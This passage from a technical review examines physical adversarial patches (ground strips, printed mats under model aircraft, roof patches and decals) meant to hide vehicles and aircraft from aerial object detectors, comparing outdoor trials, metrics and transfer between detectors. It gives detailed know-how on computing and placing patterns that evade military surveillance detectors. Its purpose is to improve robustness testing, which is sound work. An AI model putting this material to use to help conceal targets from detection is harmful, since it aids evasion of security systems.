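| **Outdoor ratio, white car** | 0.285 | 0.748 |

In the digital test, the optimised strips lowered scores more than the optimised roof patches did, and the gap is wider when each is compared with its random control. The optimised strips cut scores by 0.594 more than random strips did, while the optimised roof patches cut them by 0.422 more than random patches did. Outdoors, the roof patches worked better than the strips for both cars.

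Converting the ratios into reductions shows that the change came from the strips, whose reduction fell from 0.814 digitally to 0.571 outdoors on the grey car and 0.252 on the white one. The roof patches did at least as well outdoors, with reductions of 0.749 and 0.715 against 0.712 digitally. If the bare white car scored about 0.9, as bare cars did in the published example pictures, it still averaged about 0.67 between the strips. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would probably have found it in many frames.

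The reversal rests on very little footage. The side-street video shows two cars in 4,699 frames with patches (a little over three minutes) and 526 without (21 seconds), and the frames with patches are divided among eight combinations of car, layout, light and movement. Results also varied greatly for reasons unrelated to the strips. On the white car in sunlight, the ratio for a roof patch was 0.285 in the side street and 0.746 in the car park, where Du and colleagues used a pattern computed for that scene. That difference is as large as the one between roof patch and strips on the same car. Two cars in one street are too few to establish the ranking, though it may well hold up in a larger trial.

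### The 2026 re-run was digital only

Woo and Lee (2026) repeated the digital half of the experiment in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They could do this because the original detector weights, the pictures of both scenes and some of the outdoor images can be downloaded, according to the instructions Kegard reproduces in *adversarial-yolov3-cowc*. On the side-street pictures, the optimised strips cut objectness by 85.51% and the optimised roof patches cut it by 72.59%, close to the original 81.4% and 71.2%. Random strips cut it by 20.65% and random roof patches by 29.06%.

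Woo and Lee also tried a layout with only two strips, one on each side of the car. It cut objectness by 67.43%, which was 18 percentage points less than the reduction with three strips.

Their article also describes printing and filming the patches and has a table of outdoor results, but those results come from Du and colleagues' trial. The evidence for the reversal is therefore still a single trial. The table's caption cites Du and colleagues, all eleven ratios match theirs to the third decimal place, and the totals of 5,225 and 2,126 frames are the sums of the original counts. In an earlier Korean conference abstract, *Evaluating Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detectors in Satellite Aerial Imegery*, Woo and Lee state that they ran the digital test themselves and took the outdoor table from Du and colleagues.

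The re-run adds a test of the smoothness weight γ, using the three strips trained with weather effects. With γ at zero, the strips cut objectness by only 33.18%. The reduction rose to 80.79% at γ = 1 and 79.37% at γ = 2.5, then fell to 47.19% at γ = 40, where the pattern was almost a single colour. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely reason why a smoothness penalty helped even though nothing was printed. Shrinking an image mixes neighbouring colours and washes out fine patterns.

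A badly tuned attack did little more than random strips against a detector that a well-tuned attack defeated, so a failed attack can give testers false confidence in a detector. Before counting a failed attack in a detector's favour, testers should show that the same attack works on another detector, or at least report how it was tuned.

### A separate trial in the desert

By contrast, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate outdoor trial in which the researchers could not find one frame, across 22 video sequences, where a patch worked as intended. They fixed patches 4 feet (1.2 m) square to the roof of a Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route through a desert property in California. A drone filmed the drive, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 m). They used Lee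 and Kolter's method, which raises the detector's overall error instead of lowering its highest score. A successful patch would have made the detector report false objects on the patch and miss real ones nearby.

The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. Printing had not ruined the patches, since printed ones set off false detections in close-up phone pictures, and a pattern pasted digitally into a desert picture also worked. They suspected scale instead. Each pixel in their satellite training pictures covered 30 cm of ground, so a pattern 160 pixels wide corresponded to a sheet 48 m across, 40 times wider than the one they printed. In one digital example, resizing the patch to 89.5% removed its effect. Random resizing during training should help, but the one pattern they trained that way did no better outdoors.

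Du and colleagues, by contrast, computed each pattern at the size of the real sheet, using pictures of the real street. The two trials are compatible if a patch needs this preparation to work. In that case, the desert result suggests that the detectors can resist an attacker who doesn't know the camera's height, but it doesn't show that they would resist one who does.

### Why the strips may have done worse outdoors

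Woo and Lee suggest that changes of viewpoint, partial hiding, and small errors of placement and scale make ground strips less effective, whereas a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view. Some of these explanations fit the original data better than others.

Movement cannot explain why the strips did worse than the roof patches, because the cars were stationary in both cases. A changing viewpoint is also a doubtful explanation, since the camera was pointed at a parked car from a building.

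The viewing angle is a more plausible explanation. If the car is treated as a box 1.5 m high, then seen from 10° off the vertical it hides 26 cm of ground on its far side, enough to cover a 20 cm strip lying against it. At 45° it hides 1.5 m. Digital pasting shows every strip whole, whatever the angle. Woo and Lee's two-strip layout gives a rough idea of the effect of losing a strip, though they computed that pattern for two strips and removed the one at the end of the car. The 18-point loss there would explain most of the grey car's 24-point shortfall, but not the white car's 56-point shortfall.

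Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, found the same kind of error when they compared digital tests of patches fixed to objects with real photographs in seven scenes. Predictions made by pasting patches into flat images agreed with the photographs 93.54% of the time overall, but in close, slanting views the pasted patches could succeed often while the printed ones almost never did. Rendering the patch inside a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene raised agreement to 99.30%. Outdoor results need to be reported angle by angle because an average over all angles can hide a complete failure at some of them.

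Misalignment between the strips is also plausible. The training varied the size and rotation of the whole pattern, but none of the listed variations moves one strip relative to the others, as happens when people lay three long sheets by hand. A roof patch is a single sheet, so it cannot become misaligned in this way.

The strips are also very narrow. Hartnett and colleagues give the resolution of COWC as 15 cm per pixel. If the street pictures had a similar scale, a strip would be little more than one pixel wide, while the roof patch would be about 8 by 6 pixels. The digital test also shrinks the strips, so narrowness alone doesn't explain the gap. But a small blur from the lens or video compression would mix a one-pixel strip with the road and leave the middle of a roof patch intact.

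Strong sunlight can stop a patch from working by overexposing the picture. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) put a printed patch beside household objects and found that it lost its effect once the brightest parts of the image turned pure white. Brightening the picture digitally did not reproduce this. But in the side street, the roof patches worked about as well in sun as in shade on the grey car (0.251 and 0.255), and only somewhat worse in sun than in shade on the white one (0.285 and 0.197). Sunlight could explain the reversal only if it affected paper on the ground much more than paper on a roof.

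None of these explanations has been tested directly. The easiest test would be to photograph the strips in place, measure how much of each is visible and where it lies, then digitally paste the pattern into a picture without strips, using the same gaps and offsets. If the digital result drops to the outdoor level, geometry is the cause. If it stays high, the next things to check are printing, light and the camera.

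### The choice of measure changes the verdict

Woo and Lee reported both mAP and objectness. The figures below are for the side-street pictures with no weather effects added at test time. A stronger attack gives a larger fall in objectness and a lower mAP.

| Layout | Pattern | Fall in objectness | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No patch** | | | 56.22 |
| **Roof** | Random | 29.06% | 20.01 |
| | Optimised | 72.59% | 5.98 |
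| | Optimised with weather | 53.76% | 4.10 |
| **Three strips** | Random | 20.65% | 27.28 |
| | Optimised | 85.51% | 7.46 |
| | Optimised with weather | 79.37% | 4.93 |
| **Two strips** | Random | 15.66% | 39.65 |
| | Optimised | 67.43% | 10.85 |
| | Optimised with weather | 66.46% | 5.54 |

Optimised patterns beat random ones on both measures, but the measures give different results on almost every finer comparison. Woo and Lee nonetheless describe them as consistent.

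Random strips reduce the detector's objectness score about a quarter as much as optimised strips do. They reduce its mAP from 56.22 to 27.28, a fall of 28.94 points, compared with 48.76 points for the optimised strips. Laying down strips of any pattern therefore accounts for 59% of the fall in mAP. For roof patches the share is 72%. These shares are somewhat too high, because mAP cannot go below zero and a random pattern that has already removed half of it leaves less for the optimised one to remove. The optimised pattern still removes nearly three-quarters of the mAP that random strips leave. But comparing only the bare car with the optimised strips would greatly overstate the effect of optimising the pattern.

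Adding any object to a scene may affect detection more in overhead pictures, because the object is large next to a small car. Bagley and colleagues pasted patches onto people in ordinary photographs. A random patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision only from 100 to 92.23, about a tenth of the drop caused by a standard optimised patch, which lowered it to 24.97.

The ranking of the layouts also changes with the metric. In the digital test, the three strips beat the roof patch by objectness but lose to it narrowly by mAP. On Woo and Lee's mAP figures, the roof patch was already ahead before the outdoor tests, so there is no reversal to explain. Du and colleagues, however, report that the strips also won by average precision in their own digital test. A gap of 1.5 points that changes sign between two runs is probably too small to rank the layouts.

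Objectness and mAP differ most on whether adding weather effects in training helps the attacker. Woo and Lee conclude, as Du and colleagues did earlier, that it does not. Woo and Lee's objectness results support this for all three layouts, but by mAP, training with weather makes the attack stronger for all three, whether or not the test pictures also have weather added. Du and colleagues found that weather training weakened the attack on both measures. A tester looking for the worst case should keep both versions of the pattern, even though the weather version does worse on objectness.

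The measures can disagree this much because objectness reduction covers only the cars that the detector originally found, while average precision also falls when the detector adds false boxes or draws a box of the wrong size around a car it has found. For example, if a car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 m had strips half a metre away from three of its sides, a box around the car and the strips together would measure 5.2 by 3.2 m. The car would fill 49% of that box, just below the usual requirement of 50% overlap, so the scoring would record one missed car and one false detection even though the detector had drawn a box around the car. Woo and Lee do not report how many of the detector's errors were of this kind.

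Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, show the problem in pictures of pedestrians wearing patches. In their examples, mAP was close to zero even though the detector had not completely missed anyone, because it had split people into several boxes or boxed only part of them. They propose to count a person as hidden only if no box touches the person at all. That is strict about each person, but they count a picture as a success for the attacker if any one person in it is hidden, which overstates the attack's success in crowded scenes. Counting each vehicle separately avoids this.

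Hartnett and colleagues report an even starker case in their digital tests. One of their detectors, trained on drone pictures of a single type of military vehicle, had an mAP of 0.71. A trained patch reduced it to 0.14, and a larger one to 0.02. Average recall, which reflects the share of real vehicles found, fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 and 0.73, respectively. The patches caused many false detections, but the detector still drew a box around the vehicle itself, so the mAP alone would misleadingly suggest that the patches had hidden it. Some vehicles might still have fallen below a working confidence threshold, because this kind of recall also counts boxes with low scores.

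The most useful measure of a patch meant to hide a vehicle is the share of vehicles the detector misses at its working threshold. False detections per image should be reported separately, because an operator who sees six boxes around a parked car has a different problem from one who sees none.

### Outdoor trials need printed controls

Du and colleagues tested random patterns only digitally. Every patch they printed carried an optimised pattern, so part of the outdoor effect may have come from placing any strips beside the car. The printed strips reduced the white car's score by 25%, close to the 22% reduction from random strips in the digital test, so this result is hardly evidence that the optimised pattern still worked after printing. The grey car's score fell by 57%, which is much harder to explain by the mere presence of strips.

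The same doubt applies to roof patches in the car park. Random roof patches cut scores there by 51% in digital tests. In outdoor tests, optimised roof patches cut the grey car's score by 49%, the white car's by 25% and the blue car's by 79%. Only the blue car's drop was clearly larger than the one from random patches in the digital tests. This comparison of digital and outdoor results is loose, but it is the only one available without a printed control.

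In *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022), the experimenters filmed toy cars with a patch meant to make YOLO mislabel them. The patch succeeded 95.9% of the time, while a printed random patch of the same size and shape succeeded 3.7% of the time. A random patch is cheap to print, and the comparison shows that the effect on those toy cars came from the pattern rather than from the mere presence of a patch, which three minutes of street video without a control can't show.

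Bagley and colleagues went further by adding controls. They placed life-sized cardboard figures in front of a camera and showed each patch in turn on a screen, which kept position, angle and lighting the same. Besides the optimised patterns, the screen showed random noise and plain black. They found that the detector's score for a figure with no patch fell as the camera moved away. A low score at long range may therefore not be due to the patch, so each distance needs its own baseline measured without one.

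The same design would work in a street. The tester would film a parked car with bare ground, then with blank, random and optimised strips in identical positions, changing the order from car to car. In the tests with added weather, random strips cut objectness by 29.1% in the original experiment and 10.7% in the re-run, which suggests that a single random pattern can mislead, so the tester would need more than one.

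If detection drops when blank strips are placed on the bare ground, the detector is sensitive to any change next to the car. A further drop with random strips suggests that the busy, unfamiliar texture also matters, and only the remaining drop, from random to optimised strips, can be attributed to the computed pattern. Woo and Lee describe the strips as an attack on context, which is true in the broad sense that the strips lie outside the car, but this test does not show whether the detector has learned that cars belong on roads.

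## Testing backgrounds that surround the target, and whether they fool unknown detectors

Ground strips cover only a narrow band beside a car. A larger off-target patch can surround the target completely, like a mat under a parked aircraft. In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested their Contextual Background Attack by putting such mats under model aircraft and running 20 detectors on the photographs. The mats hid most of the models, and many also worked on detectors that had not been used to compute the pattern. If that held at full size, keeping a detector secret would protect it much less than its owner might hope.

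### A pattern with an aircraft-shaped hole

To compute a mat, Lian and colleagues start from a photograph of a model aircraft on a black backdrop. A program finds the aircraft's outline and fills everything outside it with a pattern:

P = A × M + B × (1 − M)

Here A is the photograph, B is the pattern, and M is a mask that equals 1 on the aircraft and 0 elsewhere. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The program changes only B at each step, so nobody has to paint or cover the aircraft.

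Lian and colleagues trained B by pasting the whole square, including its pictured aircraft, a short distance from each real aircraft in aerial pictures. The detector could report both the pictured aircraft and the real one, and the program altered the pattern to lower both scores. Pasting the pattern around the real aircraft would have covered parts of wings and tails, because aircraft differ in shape and camera angle and a hole cut for one would not fit another.

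It lowers the average objectness score of all the aircraft the detector reports, plus 1.5 times the total variation, a smoothness penalty that Du and colleagues also used for their strips. For the objectness term, they lowered only the highest score in each picture.

Lian and colleagues chose to alter an aircraft's surroundings because heat maps of the detectors' attention showed that the pixels there influenced detection. This is weak evidence that the detectors had learned to expect aircraft on aprons, because an optimised pattern can affect detection from any pixels within the detector's receptive field, whatever the detector has learned about airfields.

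### Eighteen model aircraft and a floor of 0.2

The physical trials used 1:400 scale, so a 40 m airliner was 10 cm long. Lian and colleagues trained all 20 detectors on DOTA, a public collection of aerial pictures, and computed a mat for each detector from a second public collection. They printed the mats on an office laser printer and recorded the detectors' confidence scores for 18 model aircraft.

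The published figures are averages over the 18 models, with any detection below 0.2 counted as zero. An average of 0.000 therefore means that no aircraft reached 0.2, though the detector may still have given them scores above zero.

The table gives the average for six of the detectors. The "earlier patch" is the same group's 2022 design, computed on the detector under test and placed beside the aircraft.

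| Detector | Bare aircraft | Earlier patch beside it | Mat computed on the same detector | Mat computed on YOLOv5n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Swin Transformer** | 0.998 | 0.889 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| **Faster R-CNN** | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.264 | 0.128 |
| **VarifocalNet** | 0.921 | 0.847 | 0.438 | 0.000 |
| **SSD** | 0.996 | 0.929 | 0.000 | 0.082 |
| **YOLOv3** | 0.897 | 0.774 | 0.014 | 0.202 |
| **Mask R-CNN** | 0.933 | 0.743 | 0.126 | 0.208 |

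The earlier patches barely affected most of these detectors, even with white-box access, but the mats had a much larger effect. Ten detectors, including SSD, each missed all 18 aircraft placed on mats computed against that detector. When Lian and colleagues varied the lighting and viewing angle, again no aircraft reached a confidence score of 0.2.

Faster R-CNN's average score of 0.264 is misleading because most individual aircraft scored near one extreme or the other. Eleven were below the floor, three scored around 0.3, and four scored 0.93 or higher. Swin Transformer's average comes from a single aircraft that scored 0.40. Counting aircraft is clearer than averaging scores, and it also shows how much the threshold matters.

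| Detector | Mat computed on | Found at 0.2 | Found at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swin Transformer** | Itself | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| | YOLOv5n | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| **Faster R-CNN** | Itself | 7 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| | YOLOv5n | 5 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| **VarifocalNet** | Itself | 15 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| | YOLOv5n | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |

VarifocalNet found most of the aircraft on its own mat at a threshold of 0.2, but fewer than half at 0.5. An operator who can tolerate more false detections could recover eight aircraft by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. On the YOLOv5n mat, the same change would recover none. The results exclude scores below 0.2, so testers should keep the raw scores to check whether an even lower threshold would help.

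Eighteen aircraft models are also a small sample. A detector with a true detection rate of 15% on such mats would miss all 18 about one time in twenty. Some aircraft were harder to hide than others. On the YOLOv5n mat, seven of the 16 detectors with published scores for each aircraft found model 14, while nearly all of them missed several others. Results for each aircraft type are more useful than one average, particularly if the types that stay visible are not the ones an adversary wants to hide.

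The text of the group's shorter conference paper, *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), understates the black-box effect. It reports a fall from 0.893, 0.967 and 0.914 to 0.128, 0.029 and 0.034, but the starting figures are the scores with an older patch on the aircraft. The bare aircraft scored 0.996, 0.998 and 0.988.

### When a pattern from another detector does better

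Mats computed on YOLOv5n, a small version of YOLO, worked better against Faster R-CNN and VarifocalNet than mats computed on those detectors themselves. This is surprising because a white-box attacker, who computes the pattern on the target detector, can measure exactly how each change affects it.

For Faster R-CNN, the difference could easily be luck, because it rests on only two aircraft. The detector found seven aircraft on the mat computed on Faster R-CNN itself, and five of those same seven on the YOLOv5n mat. In the digital tests, the Faster R-CNN pattern worked slightly better, as expected. Lian and colleagues set average precision on unaltered pictures at 100%. The Faster R-CNN pattern cut it to 28.8%, and the YOLOv5n pattern cut it to 31.1%. This small advantage from white-box access disappeared with the printed mats.

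VarifocalNet, by contrast, detected 15 aircraft on one mat and none on the other, a gap far too large for the choice of aircraft to explain. A poor optimisation run could still explain it, because the published comparison has only one mat per detector, and optimisation starts from an arbitrary pattern and can end with a mediocre one.

The choice of loss might also favour YOLO. In *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection*, a review of 107 papers, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) point out that almost every aerial attack lowers an objectness score. YOLO versions up to the seventh compute that score explicitly, while some other detectors have no separate one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because SSD has no separate objectness score either, and the mat computed on it hid all 18 aircraft from SSD and from eight other detectors, including Faster R-CNN.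 The SSD mat left an average confidence of only about 0.09 across the 19 detectors it was not computed on.

The mat computed on YOLOv2 hid everything from YOLOv2 but transferred badly, leaving 0.861 on Swin Transformer and 0.728 on VarifocalNet. Lian and colleagues suggest that a pattern can learn only a little from a weak detector. The SSD result also counts against this explanation, because SSD is an old design too, and in their own digital tests it was among the easier detectors to attack.

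A white-box attack is the worst case only if the optimisation has worked. A detector that resists patterns optimised on itself may still fail against patterns optimised on another detector. Testers should therefore also include patterns from several other detectors and report the worst result.

### The missing plain mat

Lian and colleagues report no trial with a plain or randomly patterned mat. Any large printed sheet under an aircraft hides the tarmac, changes the contrast along the wings and adds a square edge, and these changes may explain some of the detector's lost confidence. The causes are hard to separate because the same mat removes the familiar surroundings, looks unlike anything in the training pictures and carries an optimised pattern.

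The mat computed on YOLOv2 provides a rough substitute for a control. It was a printed pattern under the same models, and against several detectors it did almost nothing:

| Detector | Bare aircraft | Mat computed on YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| **YOLOv5s** | 0.901 | 0.893 |
| **YOLOv5m** | 0.904 | 0.892 |
| **YOLOv3** | 0.897 | 0.879 |
| **Swin Transformer** | 0.998 | 0.861 |
| **Mask R-CNN** | 0.933 | 0.697 |
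| **RetinaNet** | 0.988 | 0.206 |
| **RepPoints** | 0.875 | 0.000 |

A strange background alone clearly does not hide an aircraft from the YOLO detectors in the table. The YOLOv5n mat lowered YOLOv5s's score to 0.206, so nearly all of that drop must come from the mat's particular pattern.

RepPoints, by contrast, missed every aircraft on the YOLOv2 and SSD mats and almost every one on the Faster R-CNN mat, where its average was 0.051. Since such different patterns all worked, the simplest explanation is that almost any busy mat would. The YOLOv2 mat is an imperfect control because its pattern was optimised, so part of its effect on RepPoints or RetinaNet may be genuine transfer. Testing a mat with a random pattern would settle whether a busy pattern is enough.

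There is some other evidence that the pattern matters. When Lian and colleagues placed their earlier patches at the same size and position as the new mats, the predictions hardly changed, although they show this in example pictures without averages for the 18 aircraft. They also varied the smoothness penalty for the SSD mat. With too little smoothing, the pattern lost much of its effect in print, and with too much it became too simple to work. *Adversarial attacks against AI powered object detection* reports that optimised patches on digital pictures of military aircraft succeeded against YOLOv8 models 78.86% of the time on average, much more often than random noise.

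The controls for ground strips also work for mats, provided the random patterns have the same colours and coarseness as the optimised one. Adding a mat printed to look like the apron would show the effect of the sheet and its edges. Adding one that looks like grass would replace the expected ground with a familiar but less likely one, so this test comes closest to measuring reliance on surroundings.

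### Beside the aircraft or around it

The earlier patches come from *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2022), which compared patches on and beside aircraft across several kinds of detector. In the best cases, average precision fell by 87.86% with white-box access and 85.48% without. When the group retested the on-aircraft patches in 2023, YOLOv2 kept 6.3% of its average precision and Swin Transformer kept 70.7%, with each pattern computed on the detector being tested.

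The 2023 article's digital results are surprising given its physical ones. In the digital tests, both kinds of off-target pattern lay beside the aircraft, and the older patches degraded detection more than the new patterns did for eight of the ten detectors tested with white-box access. In the physical trials, the new patterns surrounded the aircraft and were much more effective than the older patches.

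Most of the improvement seems to have come from surrounding the target with the new patterns, possibly in combination with how they were trained, because the patterns were not generally stronger when they lay to one side. The digital tests never tried the surrounding layout, so they could not have predicted the physical result. A tester who printed only the patterns that did best digitally would never have made most of the mats.

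Surrounding an aircraft takes a lot of material. *Spatially Adaptive and Distillation-Enhanced Mini-Patch Attacks for Remote Sensing Image Object Detection* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how to use less. A single large patch is impractical on a large target, but a smaller one is less effective, so the paper divides a fixed area among several small patches and places them where the detector is most sensitive. At equal total area, for instance 9%, this beat two earlier methods, and it succeeded 79.83% of the time against YOLOv8. Adding more patches helped less and less.

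In the published reviews of that article, one reviewer noticed that the draft gave two confidence thresholds for its evaluation, 0.25 in one place and 0.40 in another. Yang and colleagues corrected the inconsistency. In their physical test, a camera rephotographed pictures with printed patches attached, which the same reviewer described as a laboratory proxy for observation from the air. The test provides little evidence about how much area a full-size target would need.

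### How much a black-box result depends on shared data

The YOLOv5n mat hid every aircraft from RetinaNet and Cascade R-CNN, whose designs are quite different from YOLOv5n's, but left 0.391 on YOLOv5m, a close relative of YOLOv5n. At first sight, this contradicts what is often said about transfer, that it depends on similarity between models. *ColorFD* (2026), a study of black-box attacks on aerial detectors, states that attacks using a substitute model depend strongly on how closely that model resembles the target.

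That comparison mixes how similar two detectors are with how hard the target is to fool, and the YOLOv5 models were hard to fool with any mat. It is better to compare sources against a single target. Mats from the four other YOLOv5 models left YOLOv5s with scores between 0.187 and 0.314. Those from Faster R-CNN, Swin Transformer and YOLOv3 left it with scores between 0.444 and 0.502, and the one from YOLOv2 left it with 0.893. Similarity helped, although the SSD mat, at 0.271, did better than two of the mats from the YOLOv5 family.

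Lian and colleagues also write that no average exceeded 0.208 when they used the YOLOv5n mat on other detectors. That is true of the 16 detectors in their detailed table, which leaves out YOLOv5m.

All 20 detectors were trained on the same public images, so the attacker in these trials had no access to the target detector's internals but did have a substitute trained on the same data. An armed force that trains its detectors on its own classified images would deny an adversary that advantage. How much this would help against mats is unknown. A tester could find out by computing the mats' patterns on detectors trained on a different set of images from the detector under test.

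Other results are mixed. Shrestha and colleagues describe a car-roof patch computed on YOLOv3 that transferred well to YOLO versions 5 to 9 but poorly to Faster R-CNN. They also describe a patch for multi-camera systems that failed completely on a transformer-based relative of the system it was made for. An attacker can also compute one pattern against several models at once. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this with background patches in *Dual Ensemble Enhanced Physical Attacks on Aerial Detection*, arguing that training against a single model limits both strength and transfer. A test that uses only single-model patterns may therefore underestimate a capable adversary.

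### From models to full size

No published trial appears to have surrounded a full-size aircraft with an optimised mat. A scale model reproduces the shapes in the picture and allows dozens of comparisons indoors, but it leaves out haze, weather, and the dirt and creases of a sheet covering an apron. A square mat for an aircraft 40 m long and 40 m wide would cover 1,600 m², including the ground under the aircraft, and installers would have to join hundreds of printed pieces without visible gaps.

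Resolution is easier to check. The tester can shrink the photographs of the models until each aircraft covers as many pixels as it would in an operational picture, then run the detector again. If the effect disappears, the mat depended on detail that the real sensor would not record.

The closest full-size tests used patches on vehicles and on the ground nearby. Du and colleagues' strips around real cars lost much of their effect outdoors, and in the desert trial by Hartnett and colleagues, no patch worked as intended in any frame. The patches in both studies were small in the image. A mat as wide as the aircraft always covers at least as many pixels as the aircraft does, so it can't become too small to see while the aircraft remains clear. That doesn't establish whether its pattern would still work at a different scale.

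### RAND's argument that hiding this way is hard

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) argue that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They generalise from the desert work and several digital experiments. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge about the target system and are hard to carry out physically, and an adversary often has cheaper methods that work better. The report leaves decoys for future work, so its conclusion covers only missed detections.

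The paper's own figures weaken the point about knowledge. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny everyday pictures, and attacked it using five levels of information.

| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy, from 73% |
|---|---|
| **Everything, including the model's internals** | 65 points |
| **Training data and design** | 63 points |
| **Training data only** | 57 points |
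| **Design only** | 58 points |
| **Neither** | 55 points |

An attacker who knew nothing about the model achieved 85% of the full effect. Blurring that attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor reduced this by only two more points. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks can work without knowledge of the model, and say the difficulty is building a good enough substitute. The experiment altered every pixel of a digital image, which no printed mat can do, so it shows that an attack can work without knowledge of the model but doesn't show whether painted or printed patterns would work. Lian and colleagues' transfer results suggest that printed patterns can also work this way, though only against detectors trained on shared data.

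The physical argument is stronger. In the RAND trial, patches could split a Jeep into two detections from a height of about 100 feet (30 m), but they had no effect above roughly that height. This seems to be the trial that Hartnett and colleagues describe, in which splitting the detection would not have counted as the intended result. Zhang and colleagues estimate that patches would need to be at least the size of football fields to affect sensors at realistic distances. They add that a patch that worked in 99% of frames would still let a video detector find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to follow it.

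The 3.3 seconds is an average, and failures tend to cluster in neighbouring frames. A detector that finds the target for one second and then misses it for 99 has the same detection rate but produces a much poorer track. The calculation also doesn't apply to a system that takes a single satellite picture a day.

Zhang and colleagues exempt stationary or semi-permanent targets of high value from their objection about size, and a parked bomber is such a target. The 1,600 m² mat would cover less than a third of an American football field, on ground the adversary already controls. Their objection is persuasive for a moving vehicle but much less so for an airbase.

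The claim about cheaper methods is probably right for most adversaries. Netting and foliage require no computer, no substitute model and no guess about the camera's height, and ordinary camouflage lowered the mAP of Stein and colleagues' detector by about 30 points. Anyone looking at the picture would also notice a brightly patterned mat the size of an aircraft. That matters less in scenarios like Zhang and colleagues', where human reviewers check positive detections and see only a small part of everything else.

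Zhang and colleagues at RAND estimate how likely an adversary is to succeed in practice, whereas Du and colleagues' white-box trial measures how badly the detector can fail when conditions favour the attacker. This worst-case result is useful because a model can leak, and attackers can get much of the same effect through transfer even if it doesn't. However, it does not predict what will happen in the field. RAND's team recommends that the US military run such tests to measure attack rates on the models it uses.

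Later work has tended to test both levels of knowledge without settling how likely either is. *ARMOR* (2026), which studies roof patches on cars, tests its defence against an attacker who does not know about the defence and one who has the retrained model and optimises against it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) largely agrees with RAND, saying that academic attacks often ignore operational conditions and may fail in the real world. It considers an ordinary cyber attack on the system more practical for an attacker who already has network access.

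Shrestha and colleagues find that the published evidence still consists mostly of white-box attacks, with limited physical testing. Only 26 of the 107 papers they reviewed used a specific detector design. YOLO appears in 21 of those and transformer-based or similar detectors in four. They cite one attack on cars that kept an 87% success rate with the camera at 105 to 120 m, well above RAND's 30 m, but its patches had been scaled to the camera's recorded height, which an adversary on the ground would have to guess. They also credit Woo and Lee with showing that patches on a vehicle work better than patches around it once deployed, but those outdoor figures are Du and colleagues' own, so the review adds no second trial.

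## Testing paint, tyres and patterns on the target itself

Unlike strips and mats, paint moves with the vehicle. It also changes the vehicle's own pixels, so it doesn't have to influence the detector from elsewhere in the image. But anything fixed to a vehicle also covers part of it, which makes the cause of a lower score hard to identify. A patterned sheet on a roof may lower the score through its design, by hiding the windscreen, or by making the vehicle unlike those in the training pictures.

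### Where the target and its surroundings meet

A detector finds a vehicle partly by its contrast with the ground in colour, brightness and texture. Camouflage that copies the scene reduces this contrast, so its effect depends on both the target and the surroundings. Sand-coloured paint makes a lorry harder to detect in a desert but easier in a green field. This can happen even if the detector hasn't learned where lorries usually appear.

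A tester can measure the effect of contrast by photographing a painted vehicle and an ordinary one on two kinds of ground, one that the paint matches and one that it doesn't. Suppose the detector finds the ordinary vehicle 90% of the time on both. If it finds the painted one 50% of the time on matching ground and 85% on the other, most of the drop comes from lost contrast. If it finds the painted one 50% of the time on both, the paint itself is responsible, because it is either unfamiliar to the detector or optimised to fool it.

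### Patches on aircraft and decals on cars

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, working mainly at TNO, used patches to try to hide aircraft from aerial detection. They knew of no earlier attempt to hide objects from aerial detectors this way. They computed patterns against YOLOv2 on 2,200 pictures of aircraft and tested them on 850 others. Aircraft seen from above can point in any direction, so the program rotated each patch at random, and the resulting patterns were mostly circular. They used patches of random noise as a control.

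| Patch | Share of the aircraft's box | Average precision, random | Average precision, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large, on the aircraft** | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| **Small, on the aircraft** | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| **Large, beside the aircraft** | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The baseline is 100% because YOLOv2's detections in the unaltered pictures served as the correct answers. The large patch lowered the score most, but random noise of the same size caused half as large a drop. The small patch is better evidence that the pattern itself matters, since noise of that size lowered the score by only 6 points and optimisation lowered it by another 56. A less colourful small patch, meant to go unnoticed by people and automatic patch detectors, was much less effective.

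The size at which a patch was computed also mattered. When Adhikari and colleagues shrank the large patch to the small size, it beat its control by 23.6 points, less than half the margin of the patch computed at that size. They did not print any patches, though they expected a real one to have a similar effect. In later outdoor tests, Du and colleagues' roof patches kept much of their effect in one street, but Hartnett and colleagues' patches failed in the desert.

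Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were about 46% less vivid than the ones requested. They then computed 2 m roof decals for simulated vehicles, limiting some to colours the printer could produce, and compared each with an ordinary decal of the same size.

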